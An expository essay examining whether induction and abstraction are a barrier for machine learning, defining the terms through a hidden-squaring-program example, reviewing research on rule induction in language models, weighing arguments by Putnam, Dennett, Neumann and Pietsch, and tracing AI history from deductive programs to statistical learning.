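# Are induction and abstraction a barrier for machine learning?

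## Deduction, induction, abduction and abstraction

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn rules from data. In older kinds of program, people wrote the rules by hand. Some critics think machine learning has reached a barrier, arguing that artificial intelligence grew out of deduction and fixed cause-and-effect rules, while people think mainly by induction and abstraction, which current machine learning cannot acquire. Much of this argument depends on what the terms mean, and one small example is enough to define them.

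Suppose a program takes in a whole number and gives back another. Nobody has seen its code. Four runs have produced these pairs:

1 → 1
2 → 4
3 → 9
4 → 16

### Four things to do with the pairs

If the programmer announces that the program squares every whole number it is given, it follows that an input of 5 gives 25. This is deduction, inference in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The guarantee is possible because the conclusion adds nothing to the premises; the claim about every whole number already covered 5. If the programmer was lying, 25 may be wrong, but the error is in the premise and the inference is still valid.

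Without the programmer, we have only the pairs, and most people will guess that the rule is squaring. That guess is an induction, an inference from observed cases to a general rule or to unobserved cases. An induction can be wrong even when every observation is right. For example, the rule n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) gives exactly the four pairs above, because one of the brackets is zero for each input from 1 to 4, but for 5 it gives 49 instead of 25. Multiplying the bracketed part by any number produces a rule that fits just as well, so infinitely many rules fit the pairs. A fifth run that returned 49 would refute the guess of squaring, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added.

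People prefer squaring because it is simpler, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, a survey of reasoning in language models, build that preference into their definition. Given examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a set H of possible rules and a measure C of a rule's complexity, induction picks

h* = the rule h in H with the smallest C(h), among those for which h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i.

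The measure C must come from outside the examples. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the examples equally well. The question of how such a preference could be justified is the old philosophical problem of induction.

Mathematical induction is deductive, despite its name. The name goes back to an 1838 encyclopedia article by the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, which Kolpas's *Mathematical Treasure* transcribes in part. De Morgan's first example happens to fit the four pairs: 1 = 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Someone who notices that sums of successive odd numbers keep coming out as squares, and expects this to continue, has made an ordinary induction. De Morgan proved that it always continues. In slightly changed notation, suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n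 + 1)², so the claim also holds for n + 1. It holds for 1, hence for 2, hence for 3, and so on without end. The proof covers infinitely many cases, and each step follows with certainty. De Morgan mostly wrote "successive induction" and used "mathematical induction" only in passing at the end, but the latter name stuck. His proof doesn't help with the hidden program, because it concerns sums of odd numbers and nobody knows whether the program computes them.

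Suppose the notebook records a further run as 6 → 63, where squaring gives 36. We could throw out the rule, or we could suspect that whoever wrote down the result swapped the digits. Nobody saw that happen, but we have reason to believe it because it would explain the 63. Inferring a hypothesis because it would explain what was observed is called abduction, a term coined by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In his schema, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, if a surprising fact C is observed, and C would be a matter of course if A were true, then there is reason to suspect A. The encyclopedia's *Abduction* (2011) describes a similar problem in nineteenth-century astronomy. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen eighth planet, and observers soon found Neptune.

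Abduction can go wrong because it picks the best explanation among those someone has thought of, and the true one may not be among them. For example, the program may really reverse the digits of its answer for inputs above 5. Peirce used "abduction" mainly to mean coming up with hypotheses, while modern philosophers mostly use it to mean judging them. These are different skills, and a machine might have one without the other.

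The border between induction and abduction is also less clear than the notebook suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "induction" for inferences that rest on observed frequencies alone, so choosing squaring because it best explains the pairs is already abduction. Researchers who test language models tend to classify an inference by its conclusion instead. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) classes the step from several cute cats to "all cats are cute" as inductive, and the step from Amy's various traits to "Amy is a cat" as abductive. By this criterion, induction produces a general rule, such as squaring, and abduction produces a particular hidden fact, such as the swapped digits.

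An abstraction is a representation that keeps what different cases share and drops the rest, so that it applies to new cases; the word also covers the forming of one. Unlike deduction, induction and abduction, an abstraction has no premises or conclusion, and it is useful or useless rather than true or false. Suppose a second puzzle turns a row of three red tiles into a red block three tiles wide and three high, and a row of two into a two-by-two block. A third puzzle does the same with small blue dots. Someone who has solved the number puzzle can solve both at a glance, provided they see that the count matters and that colour, size and kind of object do not. The description "three red tiles make a red block" keeps too much detail to apply to blue dots, while a description that drops the count as well as the colour leaves no number to square.

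*ConceptARC*, a set of grid puzzles for testing machines, uses this idea directly. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) sorts the puzzles into "concept groups", each built around one spatial or semantic concept at varying levels of complexity and abstraction. A solver that gets one puzzle in a group right and fails the others has probably relied on something other than the concept.

### What a statistical learner does

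A statistical learner is a program that sets its own parameters, which are numbers inside the program that affect its output, by fitting data. A very small learner for the four pairs could output a·n² + b·n + c for input n, where a, b and c are its parameters.

Suppose the learner starts with a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, so that it returns every number unchanged. Its outputs for the four inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the right answers are 1, 4, 9 and 16. The errors are 0, 2, 6 and 12. The average of their squares is 46. This is the training loss, which measures how badly the current parameters fit the training examples. Raising b to 2 lowers the loss to 18.5. A training procedure computes which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, moves all the parameters a little that way, and repeats. With suitably small steps, it can bring the parameters as close as needed to a = 1, b =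 0, c = 0, where the loss is zero.

This small learner could hardly have found anything but squaring, because its form ruled out the awkward alternatives. A neural network, with its millions or billions of parameters, can represent squaring, the rule that gives 49 for 5, and many others. Researchers cannot distinguish these rules by zero training loss, so they hold some pairs out of training and test the trained program on them. The rule that gives 49 for 5 fits inputs 1 to 4 perfectly but returns 409 for 7, where the held-out answer is 49.

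Sun and Saparov used this check after further training Qwen3-4B, a small existing model, on puzzles about invented hierarchies of concepts, in which the model had to supply missing facts. On held-out puzzles, its rate of exactly right answers rose by 11.0% for the shallowest hierarchies and by 1.5% for the deepest, so the model had learned something beyond the particular examples. But the held-out puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles. This is the usual arrangement, and it limits what the check can detect. For example, a program that only works on red tiles will pass if every tile in both sets is red.

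This is induction by the definition above, because the program goes from observed pairs to a rule that covers unobserved ones. The computer follows fixed instructions at every step, but that does not make the inference deductive. Given the data, the instructions determine which parameters will come out, but they guarantee nothing about what the hidden program will do with 5.

### Weights and prompt

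A language model is a statistical learner whose task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Wu and colleagues write the probability of an output y, given a prompt x, as a product over its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The parameters, usually called weights, determine all these probabilities. The loss is high wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over an enormous body of text. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

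The model can also learn from its prompt. If the prompt contains the four pairs followed by "5 →", a competent model will answer 25. If the outputs are changed to 1, 8, 27 and 64, it will answer 125, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and Wu and colleagues treat it as the main form that inductive reasoning takes in language models. The model loses what it picks up this way once the examples leave the prompt, unless other software saves them. So a model that cannot learn a new rule in its weights after training may still learn one from its prompt, and people who argue about whether models can learn new rules after training are not always talking about the same kind of learning.

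The squares are a poor test of in-context learning, though, because they appear so often in the training text that the model may simply remember how the list continues. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can work out features of a language's grammar, and tries to prevent this kind of recall. The models then relied on their prior knowledge of what is most common across languages instead of the evidence they were given.

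A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In this training, the model makes attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Given the four pairs, such a model might write that the outputs grow by 3, 5 and 7, try "square the input", check this against each pair, and then answer. Each written step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so it can drop a rule that fails on the third pair before answering. An ordinary language model can do some of this if prompted.

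The training depends on answers that a program can check. This makes induction awkward because, as Sun and Saparov point out, a checkable reward is hard to define where several hypotheses are acceptable. A program can confirm that a proposed rule reproduces the four pairs, but the rule that gives 49 also reproduces them.

### Predicting, holding and stating a rule

Saying that a system has learned a rule can mean at least three things. The system may predict new cases correctly, answering 25 for 5 and 49 for 7. It may hold the general rule, meaning that its internal workings produce the rule's output on every case the rule covers, including cases very different from the examples. Or it may be able to state the rule, in this case "square the input".

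In people too, one of these can occur without the others. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found some models about as accurate as human participants at learning logical rules from examples. It also raises the possibility that the models could not put their rules into words, just as people implicitly learn rules they cannot articulate. Conversely, a pupil may recite "square it" and then write 5 → 10. Holding a rule is the hardest of the three to establish, because correct predictions are only a sample of a system's behaviour and it takes an induction to conclude from them that the system holds the rule.

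*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) compared how well models predict from a hidden rule with how well they state it. The rules sorted objects by attributes that could be low, medium or high, for instance by requiring two attributes to be at particular levels. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule within the permitted class, and then either labelled new cases or stated the rule. Their predictions were often highly accurate, but the rules they stated were mostly poor, with irrelevant attributes added and levels allowed that the real rule excluded. Some of this gap comes from the scoring. Each prediction test had 32 cases, whereas a stated rule had to agree with the real one across the whole range of inputs (or a large fixed sample of it), so a small error could make the rule count as wrong while barely affecting prediction accuracy. The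 four models tested were also open ones from 2024 and early 2025, and none was a reasoning model. Training on both tasks together substantially improved the stated rules without making prediction worse.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a text game, where players act instead of assigning labels. A player must work out from records of earlier quests which weapon defeats a guardian. In one version, the guardian's class and role each contribute a number, and the sum is the size of the weapon needed. A ranger counts 2 and a berserker counts 1, so a ranger-berserker is defeated by a weapon of size 3. One score rewards succeeding without trying every option, and another rewards putting the rule into words. People beat the best model by 13% on average on the first score and by 30% on the second. The exact figures deserve little weight, because only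 seven people took part and the models were smaller ones such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash. Still, we would expect the wider gap in stating the rule if models often act on something that falls short of the full rule, or that they cannot express.

However, *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that, across two collections of picture-based tasks, models that stated more accurate rules also answered more accurately. The two findings are compatible, because better models can be better at both while every model still answers correctly more often than it states the correct rule.

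To find out which step failed, researchers therefore have to score the steps separately. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked models for both the solution to each *ConceptARC* puzzle and the rule in plain words, which human judges then assessed. The rule was part of the model's answer, separate from its intermediate reasoning. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* proposes pairing a test that asks for the rule with one that supplies the rule and asks only for its application. If a model can't get from the four pairs to 25, but can when told to square the input, it has trouble with induction. If it still fails when given the rule, its trouble includes deduction.

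## The argument that induction is the barrier, and its rivals

The claim that machine learning has reached a barrier usually comes wrapped in a history of computing, and it is easier to test as a list of steps:

1. The methods of artificial intelligence have been deductive, or have applied fixed rules of cause and effect.
2. People think mainly by induction and abstraction.
3. Current statistical learners cannot acquire induction and abstraction.
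4. A system without these two capacities cannot reach human-level intelligence.

Therefore, current statistical learners cannot reach human-level intelligence.

Critics rarely state premise 4, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, and premises 3 and 4 are enough to establish it. Premise 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a field that had tried induction from its first day might still have failed at it, and the habits of programmers in the 1960s don't limit what a network trained today can learn. In any case, people who tell the history this way often confine deduction to the early decades. Quillette's *The Human Skills AI Can't Replace* (2019), for example, divides the history of AI into periods by type of inference and describes the early approaches as largely deductive.

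Premise 2 matters a little more, because it is the usual reason for believing premise 4, but it's a weak reason. Even if people think mostly by induction, a machine might get the same results another way, such as by searching through enormous numbers of possibilities. People might also use induction rarely but need it for every scientific discovery, in which case premise 4 would be true even though premise 2 was false. So the argument depends mostly on premise 3, and critics who accept that premise mean quite different things by "cannot".

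### How strong a barrier?

Some critics mean that no machine could ever learn new rules and concepts as well as people do. Since human brains do this, these critics have to say that brains do something no machine could reproduce. A single machine of any design that matched people at it would refute them.

The closest thing to a formal argument that induction is a barrier comes from van Rooij and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Kempt and Lavie (2026) in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. According to their summary, van Rooij's group accepts that human thought may itself be computation, but claims to prove that re-creating it computationally would take impossible resources, even under idealised conditions. Kempt and Lavie reply that reasoning models can already correct some of their own mistakes, so the approach deserves serious attention. This is a weak reply to a proof, because defeating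 one requires either showing that its assumptions don't apply to the systems in question or building the thing it rules out.

A narrower claim is that present training methods cannot produce induction and abstraction, though some other kind of machine might. One model trained by present methods would refute this if it inferred unfamiliar rules as well as people do. Testers would have to check that the rules were absent from its training data and that nobody had written the hard part of the task into the harness, the software around the model in a test. Failures are harder to interpret. Even if twenty models fail a test, the next may pass it, so the conclusion that no such model can succeed is an inductive inference that could be wrong.

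The mildest claim is that current methods can produce induction and abstraction, but inefficiently and unreliably. A single success doesn't test this claim. Testing it requires comparing learners with people on the same test, measuring how many examples and how much computing they used, and how often they failed when someone changed the surface of the problem. François Chollet, who designed the ARC grid puzzles, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A learner that matched people on all these measures would refute the mild claim. But even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that machines cannot reach human level, because a capacity that requires many examples and much computing is still a capacity, and those requirements can fall.

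### Putnam and Dennett

In *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam questioned why the journal *Daedalus* had devoted its winter 1988 issue to artificial intelligence. He thought the field had taught us nothing important about the mind, and he presented induction as a central obstacle to simulating human intelligence. He pointed out that nobody had found a set of rules that captures induction in the way logicians' rules capture valid deduction.

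Scientists accepted general relativity when they had confirmed only a few of its predictions, so they don't choose theories just by counting successful predictions. We can add that they prefer simple theories, as the complexity measure C does in the definition of induction given earlier, but Putnam knew of such measures and thought they shed no light on how scientists really reason. Background knowledge matters too. We expect uranium atoms in the near future to behave like today's, and we are less confident that people some generations from now will share today's customs. But when a new theory conflicts with background knowledge, we sometimes give up the background knowledge, and nobody could say when that is the right choice.

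Putnam's best example, which he took from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, concerns Emerson Hall at Harvard. As far as anyone knows, nobody who has entered the building could speak Inuit. Ukuk, who lives in Alaska, speaks it. Simple induction would lead us to predict that he will lose his language if he enters. But we also believe that people don't forget languages by walking into buildings, so two generalisations with no known exceptions conflict over Ukuk. Goodman's solution was to trust the one that is better "entrenched", which Putnam takes to mean the one with more numerous and varied confirming instances. Putnam objected that as a child he had no idea how often either generalisation had held, and would still have known that the prediction was silly. He suggested that some of this good sense may be innate.

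He also doubted that a machine would see the similarities that induction starts from. Knives vary in appearance, but people make them all to cut or stab, so a learner must understand purposes to group them correctly. A Chihuahua and a Great Dane belong to one species because they could have fertile offspring, though they look like different species. This is a problem of abstraction, since the learner has to know which features to keep before it can generalise over them.

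Putnam saw two ways forward. Researchers could write all the background knowledge of a sophisticated adult into a machine, which would take generations and probably produce something unimaginative. Or they could build a device that acquired the knowledge from people, as a child does. He found this more exciting, but the device would have to understand ordinary language, and learning a language raises the same difficulties. He allowed that some learning strategy of manageable size might work for every topic, but he saw no one with an interesting idea of how it would work.

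The barrier he described was a gap in what people knew how to build. This is a much weaker claim than impossibility, and in a footnote he denied offering any proof of impossibility. He had published a proof about the limits of inductive learners in 1963, but the 1988 article doesn't use it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in the same issue with *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988). He didn't dispute that the problems were hard, but said that people in AI had already raised all of them and gone on to build models that might solve them. He cited *Induction*, a recent book by John Holland and three colleagues, which listed the difficulties more thoroughly than Putnam had and then sketched programs meant to overcome them. Dennett allowed that these programs might all be hopeless, but said the way to find out was to build and test them.

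Dennett also thought that Putnam had offered a false choice. Putnam had written that if no single "Master Program" underlies intelligence, then intelligence may consist of an astronomical number of separate tricks, in which case we might never get far in simulating it. Dennett thought the mind could be partly orderly and partly improvised, like other products of evolution, and that engineers could study such a thing piece by piece. He also noted that Putnam's first strategy, which Putnam had treated as a thought experiment, was already being tried. Douglas Lenat's CYC project was entering common knowledge into a database by hand, a task estimated to take person-centuries. Dennett conceded that most leading figures in AI were as doubtful about it as Putnam was.

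"Build it and see" is a good reply to a claimed proof that something is impossible, but Putnam had said only that nobody knew how to do it. To answer him, Dennett needed a working example, and he didn't have one. But both men mentioned connectionist models, an early form of today's neural networks, and Dennett expected them to show whose hunches were right.

Language models have since come fairly close to Putnam's second strategy. They acquire background knowledge from what people have written, though without growing up among people, and the same training procedure works for both recipes and case law. So there is now an idea about how topic-neutral learning might work. It is harder to say whether the idea is good enough, and the Ukuk example won't settle it, because a model's training data may well include Goodman or Putnam.

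### Analogy as the obstacle

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his former student Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, treat abstraction and analogy as central. Dennett mentions that Hofstadter called the hope of capturing everyday thought in one system of logic "the Boolean dream".

The pair's own work used small puzzles with strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*, because they see the change as "move the last letter one step along the alphabet". The answer *ijd* also fits, under the rule "turn the last letter into d", but it strikes people as obtuse. For *xyz*, the natural rule fails because nothing follows *z*, so the solver has to see the string in a new way.

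On this view, a machine may fail because it described the letters badly before it started comparing rules. A learner could therefore be excellent at fitting rules and still fail here, which changes the meaning of premise 3. Hofstadter and Mitchell clearly didn't think the obstacle would stop every possible machine, since they wrote a program, Copycat, to solve these puzzles.

### Neumann's level above induction

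In Reaction Wheel's *AI and the Structure of Reasoning* (2023), Jerry Neumann accepts that early AI was deductive and that human brains naturally do induction. But he thinks machines now also do induction well, and that they lack something further, which he calls Invention.

Neumann argues that deduction can't justify itself, because anyone who accepts a proof must already accept the rules of proof, a point he takes from Lewis Carroll. He guesses that we trust deduction because it has worked, which is an inductive reason. But deduction can't justify induction, as David Hume argued, and induction can't justify itself. Neumann illustrates this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's joke about a planet where everyone expects the future to be unlike the past. A visitor points out that this policy has left them all starving, and they reply that it never worked before. Since we do trust induction,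 Neumann concludes that we must have some more general way of thinking that lets us trust it.

He then argues that this sets a "hard barrier" for machines. Deductive AI never improved itself into inductive AI; people had to change the method. Likewise, he says, inductive AI may rewrite its own code and get better at induction, but it will never reach Invention.

In a postscript he identifies the reasoning part of Invention with abduction, but Invention also requires a willingness to try ideas that may be wrong, the ability to turn an explanation into something new, and intentions of one's own. He later added that abduction could support induction, because the best explanation of a regular series of observations is that some unchanging mechanism produces them. The writer Erik Larson likewise thinks AI lacks abduction, and TechTalks' *Abductive inference* quotes him dismissing even Bayesian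 networks as "variants of induction".

A system might perform a kind of inference, or stumble on it, without being able to justify it, which is a problem for Neumann's argument. The small learner described earlier used fixed arithmetic to get from four pairs of numbers to squaring, without solving Hume's problem of induction. Children also generalise without solving it. Neumann himself says that abduction can't justify itself, yet people manage to use it. He also allows that the next kind of intelligence might arise by trial and error, as ours did through evolution. Computers can run trial and error, and reinforcement learning is a version of it, so his own account leaves a way around the barrier.

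An essay in Glass Bead uses Hume against a different target, researchers who equate general intelligence with prediction, and prediction with compressing data into its shortest description. It argues that "simplest" has a definite meaning only within a particular theory, so any general-purpose measure of simplicity will be arbitrary. It is equally critical of the idea that deduction alone could make a mind. The objection about simplicity is a fair criticism of a definition of intelligence. But Hume's problem doesn't explain why machines fall short of people, because people can't solve it either.

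Neumann's second reason for pessimism was that technologies level off. Deductive AI did so after about thirty years, inductive AI was about thirty years old, and he saw signs of a plateau in 2023. But the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, came out the next year, and Kempt and Lavie describe models regularly passing new benchmarks. That leaves his claim that current systems are bad at coming up with explanations, which people can test without settling questions about justification.

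### Does machine learning do anything except induction?

Putnam thought that nobody knew how to make a machine do induction, while Neumann and Larson complain that machine learning does only that. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, defends at length the view that language models work by induction. (Followers of Karl Popper, such as the physicist David Deutsch, would reject the whole dispute, because they deny that anyone gains knowledge by induction.)

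Pietsch contrasts inductivists, who derive general relationships from particular cases almost mechanically, with hypothetico-deductivists, who propose a general theory first and then test whether the cases agree with it. He argues that training a language model is inductivist because the weights come from the training text by small adjustments, and the designers assume very little about language in advance. He concedes that computing next-token probabilities from fixed weights is strictly a deductive step, but he considers using the trained model inductive as well, because the whole path from training text to prediction is an induction.

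He also specifies which kind of induction he means. In *enumerative* induction, confidence grows with the number of cases that agree. In what he calls *variational* induction, it grows with their variety, because varied cases reveal which circumstances make a difference. For example, someone in an unfamiliar room flips one switch, leaves the others alone and watches the lights. If a light changes, the switch matters to that light, and if nothing changes, the switch probably doesn't matter.

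For text, the circumstances are the earlier tokens and the outcome is the next one. In "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", both "dog" and "German" matter to "Hund". A single unit in a network can represent this. Let x₁ be 1 if "dog" is present and 0 otherwise, let x₂ do the same for "German", and let the unit compute

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The result is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. Pietsch says this shows only that networks can represent such combinations.

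His evidence that training works this way is how developers choose their data. They look for text from as many fields as possible and usually delete repeated sentences. He reports that Lee and colleagues (2022) found this deletion made training faster and the models better. If repetition confirmed a pattern, deleting the repeats would throw evidence away. This is suggestive, but developers have other reasons to delete repeats, such as to stop a model memorising them.

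Buchholz and Raidl (2025) hold the rival view that neural networks propose hypotheses and discard the refuted ones. Pietsch replies that training adjusts the model slightly in response to each bit of data instead of discarding the model, whereas a hypothetico-deductivist wants bold guesses that risk refutation. He seems to be right about the mechanics, but his account has other problems. Flipping a switch is informative only if everything else stays the same, and a body of text offers no such control. Pietsch relies on the size and variety of the text to compensate, and says we can judge whether these were sufficient only afterwards, from the model's predictions. When a model invents facts, he attributes this to too little data, so it's hard to see what error could count against his account.

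His claim that designers assume very little is also doubtful, because the form they choose for a learner can determine which rule it finds, as the small squaring learner showed.

Pietsch also sympathises with a suggestion by Vladimir Vapnik, a pioneer of statistical learning theory, that a learner may go more or less directly from its training cases to a new case, without a general rule in between. If so, a critic could accept that machines do induction and still deny that they form abstractions, which is half of premise 3.

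Kempt and Lavie think that induction and abduction come easily to language models, but that deduction is in doubt. They report an argument by Felin and Holweg (2024) that a model with no experience of the world has no causal expectations about it, and so cannot strictly deduce anything. On this account machines reason inductively and people deductively, which is the reverse of the original story. Kempt and Lavie themselves think that imitating the steps of human reasoning can be a form of reasoning, though a brittle one.

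But they cite no test of induction. They infer that induction comes easily to models because models learn from instances, but an inductive training procedure doesn't guarantee that a model can pick up a new rule from its prompt. In the grammar test described earlier, models fell back on patterns common across languages instead of following the evidence they were given. Kempt and Lavie's doubt about deduction is also shaky. They say that a system whose output rests on probabilities can't reason validly, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author came to write it.

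The two camps are mostly addressing different questions. Pietsch describes how training turns text into weights. Putnam asked how a learner knows which of several well-supported inductions to trust, and Pietsch doesn't answer that question. A critic could accept everything Pietsch says and still hold a version of premise 3, that trained models can't reliably infer an unfamiliar rule from a few cases or choose sensibly when several rules fit. Only experiments on trained models can show whether that is true.

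## Was AI built on deduction, and do people think by induction?

The claim that artificial intelligence was built on deduction is roughly right for the leading programs from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s. It is wrong about the years before and after, and even in those decades some researchers wrote programs that learned rules from examples. The claim that people think by induction is harder to assess, because psychologists have found that people use both induction and deduction and make regular mistakes in both.

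### Programs that applied given rules

In 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. It started from the theorem and worked backwards, looking for axioms or earlier theorems that would yield it. Their General Problem Solver compared the current state of a puzzle with the goal and chose an operation that would reduce the difference. If that operation wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal. Both programs, like Herbert Gelernter's Geometry Theorem Prover, used rules of thumb to decide what to try next. Those rules could fail, but every step of a finished proof followed from earlier ones.

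*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the field, describes the birth of AI as an "anti-inductive" movement. It was a reaction against cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later wrote that he did so partly to avoid being associated with cybernetics. From 1964 to 1974, his small circle at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon received 75% of the AI research funding from the US Air Force and the defence research agency ARPA.

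The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. Cardon and colleagues give a simple example, which a program might use like this:

- Fact on file: the patient has a fever.
- Rule: IF the patient has a fever, THEN search for an infection.

The program's inference engine compares the rule's condition with the facts on file. They match, so the rule "fires" and the engine adds "search for an infection" to the file. That entry may satisfy the condition of another rule, such as one that orders a blood test, and the process continues until no more rules fire. In each firing, the engine deduces q from "if p then q" and p. A doctor had arrived at the rule by induction, over years of seeing patients, and the program received only the finished rule.

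MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, had about 600 such rules. XCON helped configure computers for the manufacturer DEC, and Reaction Wheel repeats a report that the system saved DEC about $40 million over five years. Some expert systems weren't purely deductive, because they attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but programmers had assigned the underlying numbers more or less arbitrarily.

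Rule-based translation programs worked in a similar way, with dictionaries and grammar rules that people had written. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* illustrates the difficulty of this approach with two sentences, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". A program would need the information that fruit flies exist and time flies don't to determine that "flies" is a verb only in the first. Nobody managed to write down all the facts of this kind that translation requires.

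### Programs that learned from examples

The founders' plans were broader than the programs that made them famous. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted to find out how to make machines "form abstractions and concepts". They listed networks of artificial neurons as a topic and suggested looking for ways machines could form abstractions from sensory data. In The Next Web's *Common sense is a huge blind spot for AI developers* (2021), Erik Larson says McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon assumed that deductive-style rules would be enough. This is a fair description of much of their later work, but McCarthy and Minsky's 1955 plans went beyond such rules.

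One participant brought a design for a machine that would do induction. Ray Solomonoff (1956), in *An Inductive Inference Machine*, imagined showing it correctly worked problems such as these:

    =  1 0 0 1        ~  0 1 0 1
       1 0 0 1           1 0 1 0

The machine is not told that "=" means "copy the row" and "~" means "swap the 0s and 1s". It looks for small patterns of neighbouring symbols that have predicted other symbols without exception. For instance, whenever "=" is directly to the left of a 1, there is another 1 below that 1. This covers only the first digit of a row. A second pattern helps with the rest. If a 1 has a 1 below it, a 0 to its right has a 0 below it. The machine keeps the patterns that predict well and combines them into new candidates, so it builds later abstractions from earlier ones.

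Solomonoff analysed this design on paper and admitted that it could learn only the most elementary arithmetic. He later developed a mathematical theory of induction. Grace Solomonoff (2026) recalls in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that he championed probability in AI through decades when it was unpopular.

Other inductive programs did run, including one by Arthur Samuel of IBM that learned to play checkers. It scored each position by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces on each side, and learned the weights by playing against itself. After eight to ten hours it could beat Samuel, according to *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (Mitchell, 2026), a lecture by one of the field's pioneers.

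Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, learned to classify images. Its hardware version, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors and 512 adjustable weights, which electric motors changed during training. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with only one layer of weights can't represent some very simple rules. Suppose a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, gives output 1 when

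w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

and 0 otherwise. We want it to respond when exactly one input is 1. It must respond to either input alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the unit also responds when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

Most AI researchers gave up on neural networks after this. The proof identified a real barrier, but only for the hypothesis class of a one-layer network, meaning the set of rules such a network can choose from. Networks with more layers can represent the missing rule, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how well a method called backpropagation could train them.

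Minsky's student Patrick Winston took a different approach, with a program that learned descriptions made of parts and relations, such as that of an arch. When shown a drawing of two upright bricks with a third lying across them, the program recorded the bricks and their positions. The teacher might then show the same three bricks with the uprights touching and say that this is not an arch. Winston called such an example a near miss. It differed from the arch only in that the uprights touched, so the program added a condition that they must not touch. If the next drawing had a wedge on top and the teacher called it an arch, the program changed its description of the top piece from "brick" to a more general shape. Its final description was two uprights that don't touch and that together support a roof of any shape.

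A near miss is useful because it differs from the concept in one important respect. If the uprights had touched and the roof had also been lying on the ground, the program couldn't have determined which fault disqualified the drawing. So the program did form an abstraction from examples, but a teacher who already had the concept had to choose them carefully.

Even people who built expert systems worked on induction. Bruce Buchanan's group at Stanford followed DENDRAL, an expert system for chemistry, with Meta-DENDRAL, which learned its own rules about where molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer. Each rule described a small arrangement of atoms and which of its bonds were likely to break. Buchanan told Mitchell that the group had fewer than a dozen spectra for one class of steroids, and that the rules learned from them were good enough to publish in a refereed chemistry journal.

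Ross Quinlan's ID3 program learned decision trees. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of tests, in which the result of one test determines the next. Quinlan wanted to predict the result of chess endgames with a king and rook against a king and knight. His first trees were about 95% accurate, and he reached 100% the following year. The encyclopedia article *Machine learning* traces inductive logic programming, which learns rules in formal logic, to the same symbolic tradition. Given a list of who is whose parent and some examples of grandparents, such a program can find the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z.

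These programs don't fit any history that equates "symbolic" with "deductive". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls machine learning automated induction, and distinguishes its methods partly by the language they use to express hypotheses. By that definition, Samuel's weights, Winston's arch, Quinlan's trees and the grandparent rule are all products of induction, though the arch and the grandparent rule look like textbook logic.

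The researchers didn't yet think of learning as statistics, though. Tom Dietterich, who attended the first machine learning workshop in 1980, recalls in the same Mitchell lecture that they believed each problem had one right answer, a particular logical expression. If a program found a different expression that fitted the training data equally well, they counted that as a failure. They had no standard practice of testing on separate data.

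### When induction took over

The change began partly outside AI, in work that IBM didn't think of as AI. In the 1970s a group there under Fred Jelinek tried to recognise speech by estimating how likely one word was to follow another. This took a great deal of text, much of which came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 their system had a vocabulary of five thousand words, but it needed a mainframe and a whole night to process one sentence. In the late 1980s IBM extended the approach to translation. The program learned from millions of sentence pairs which words and phrases tended to correspond, so nobody had to write the rules. Communications of the ACM reports that by about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar.

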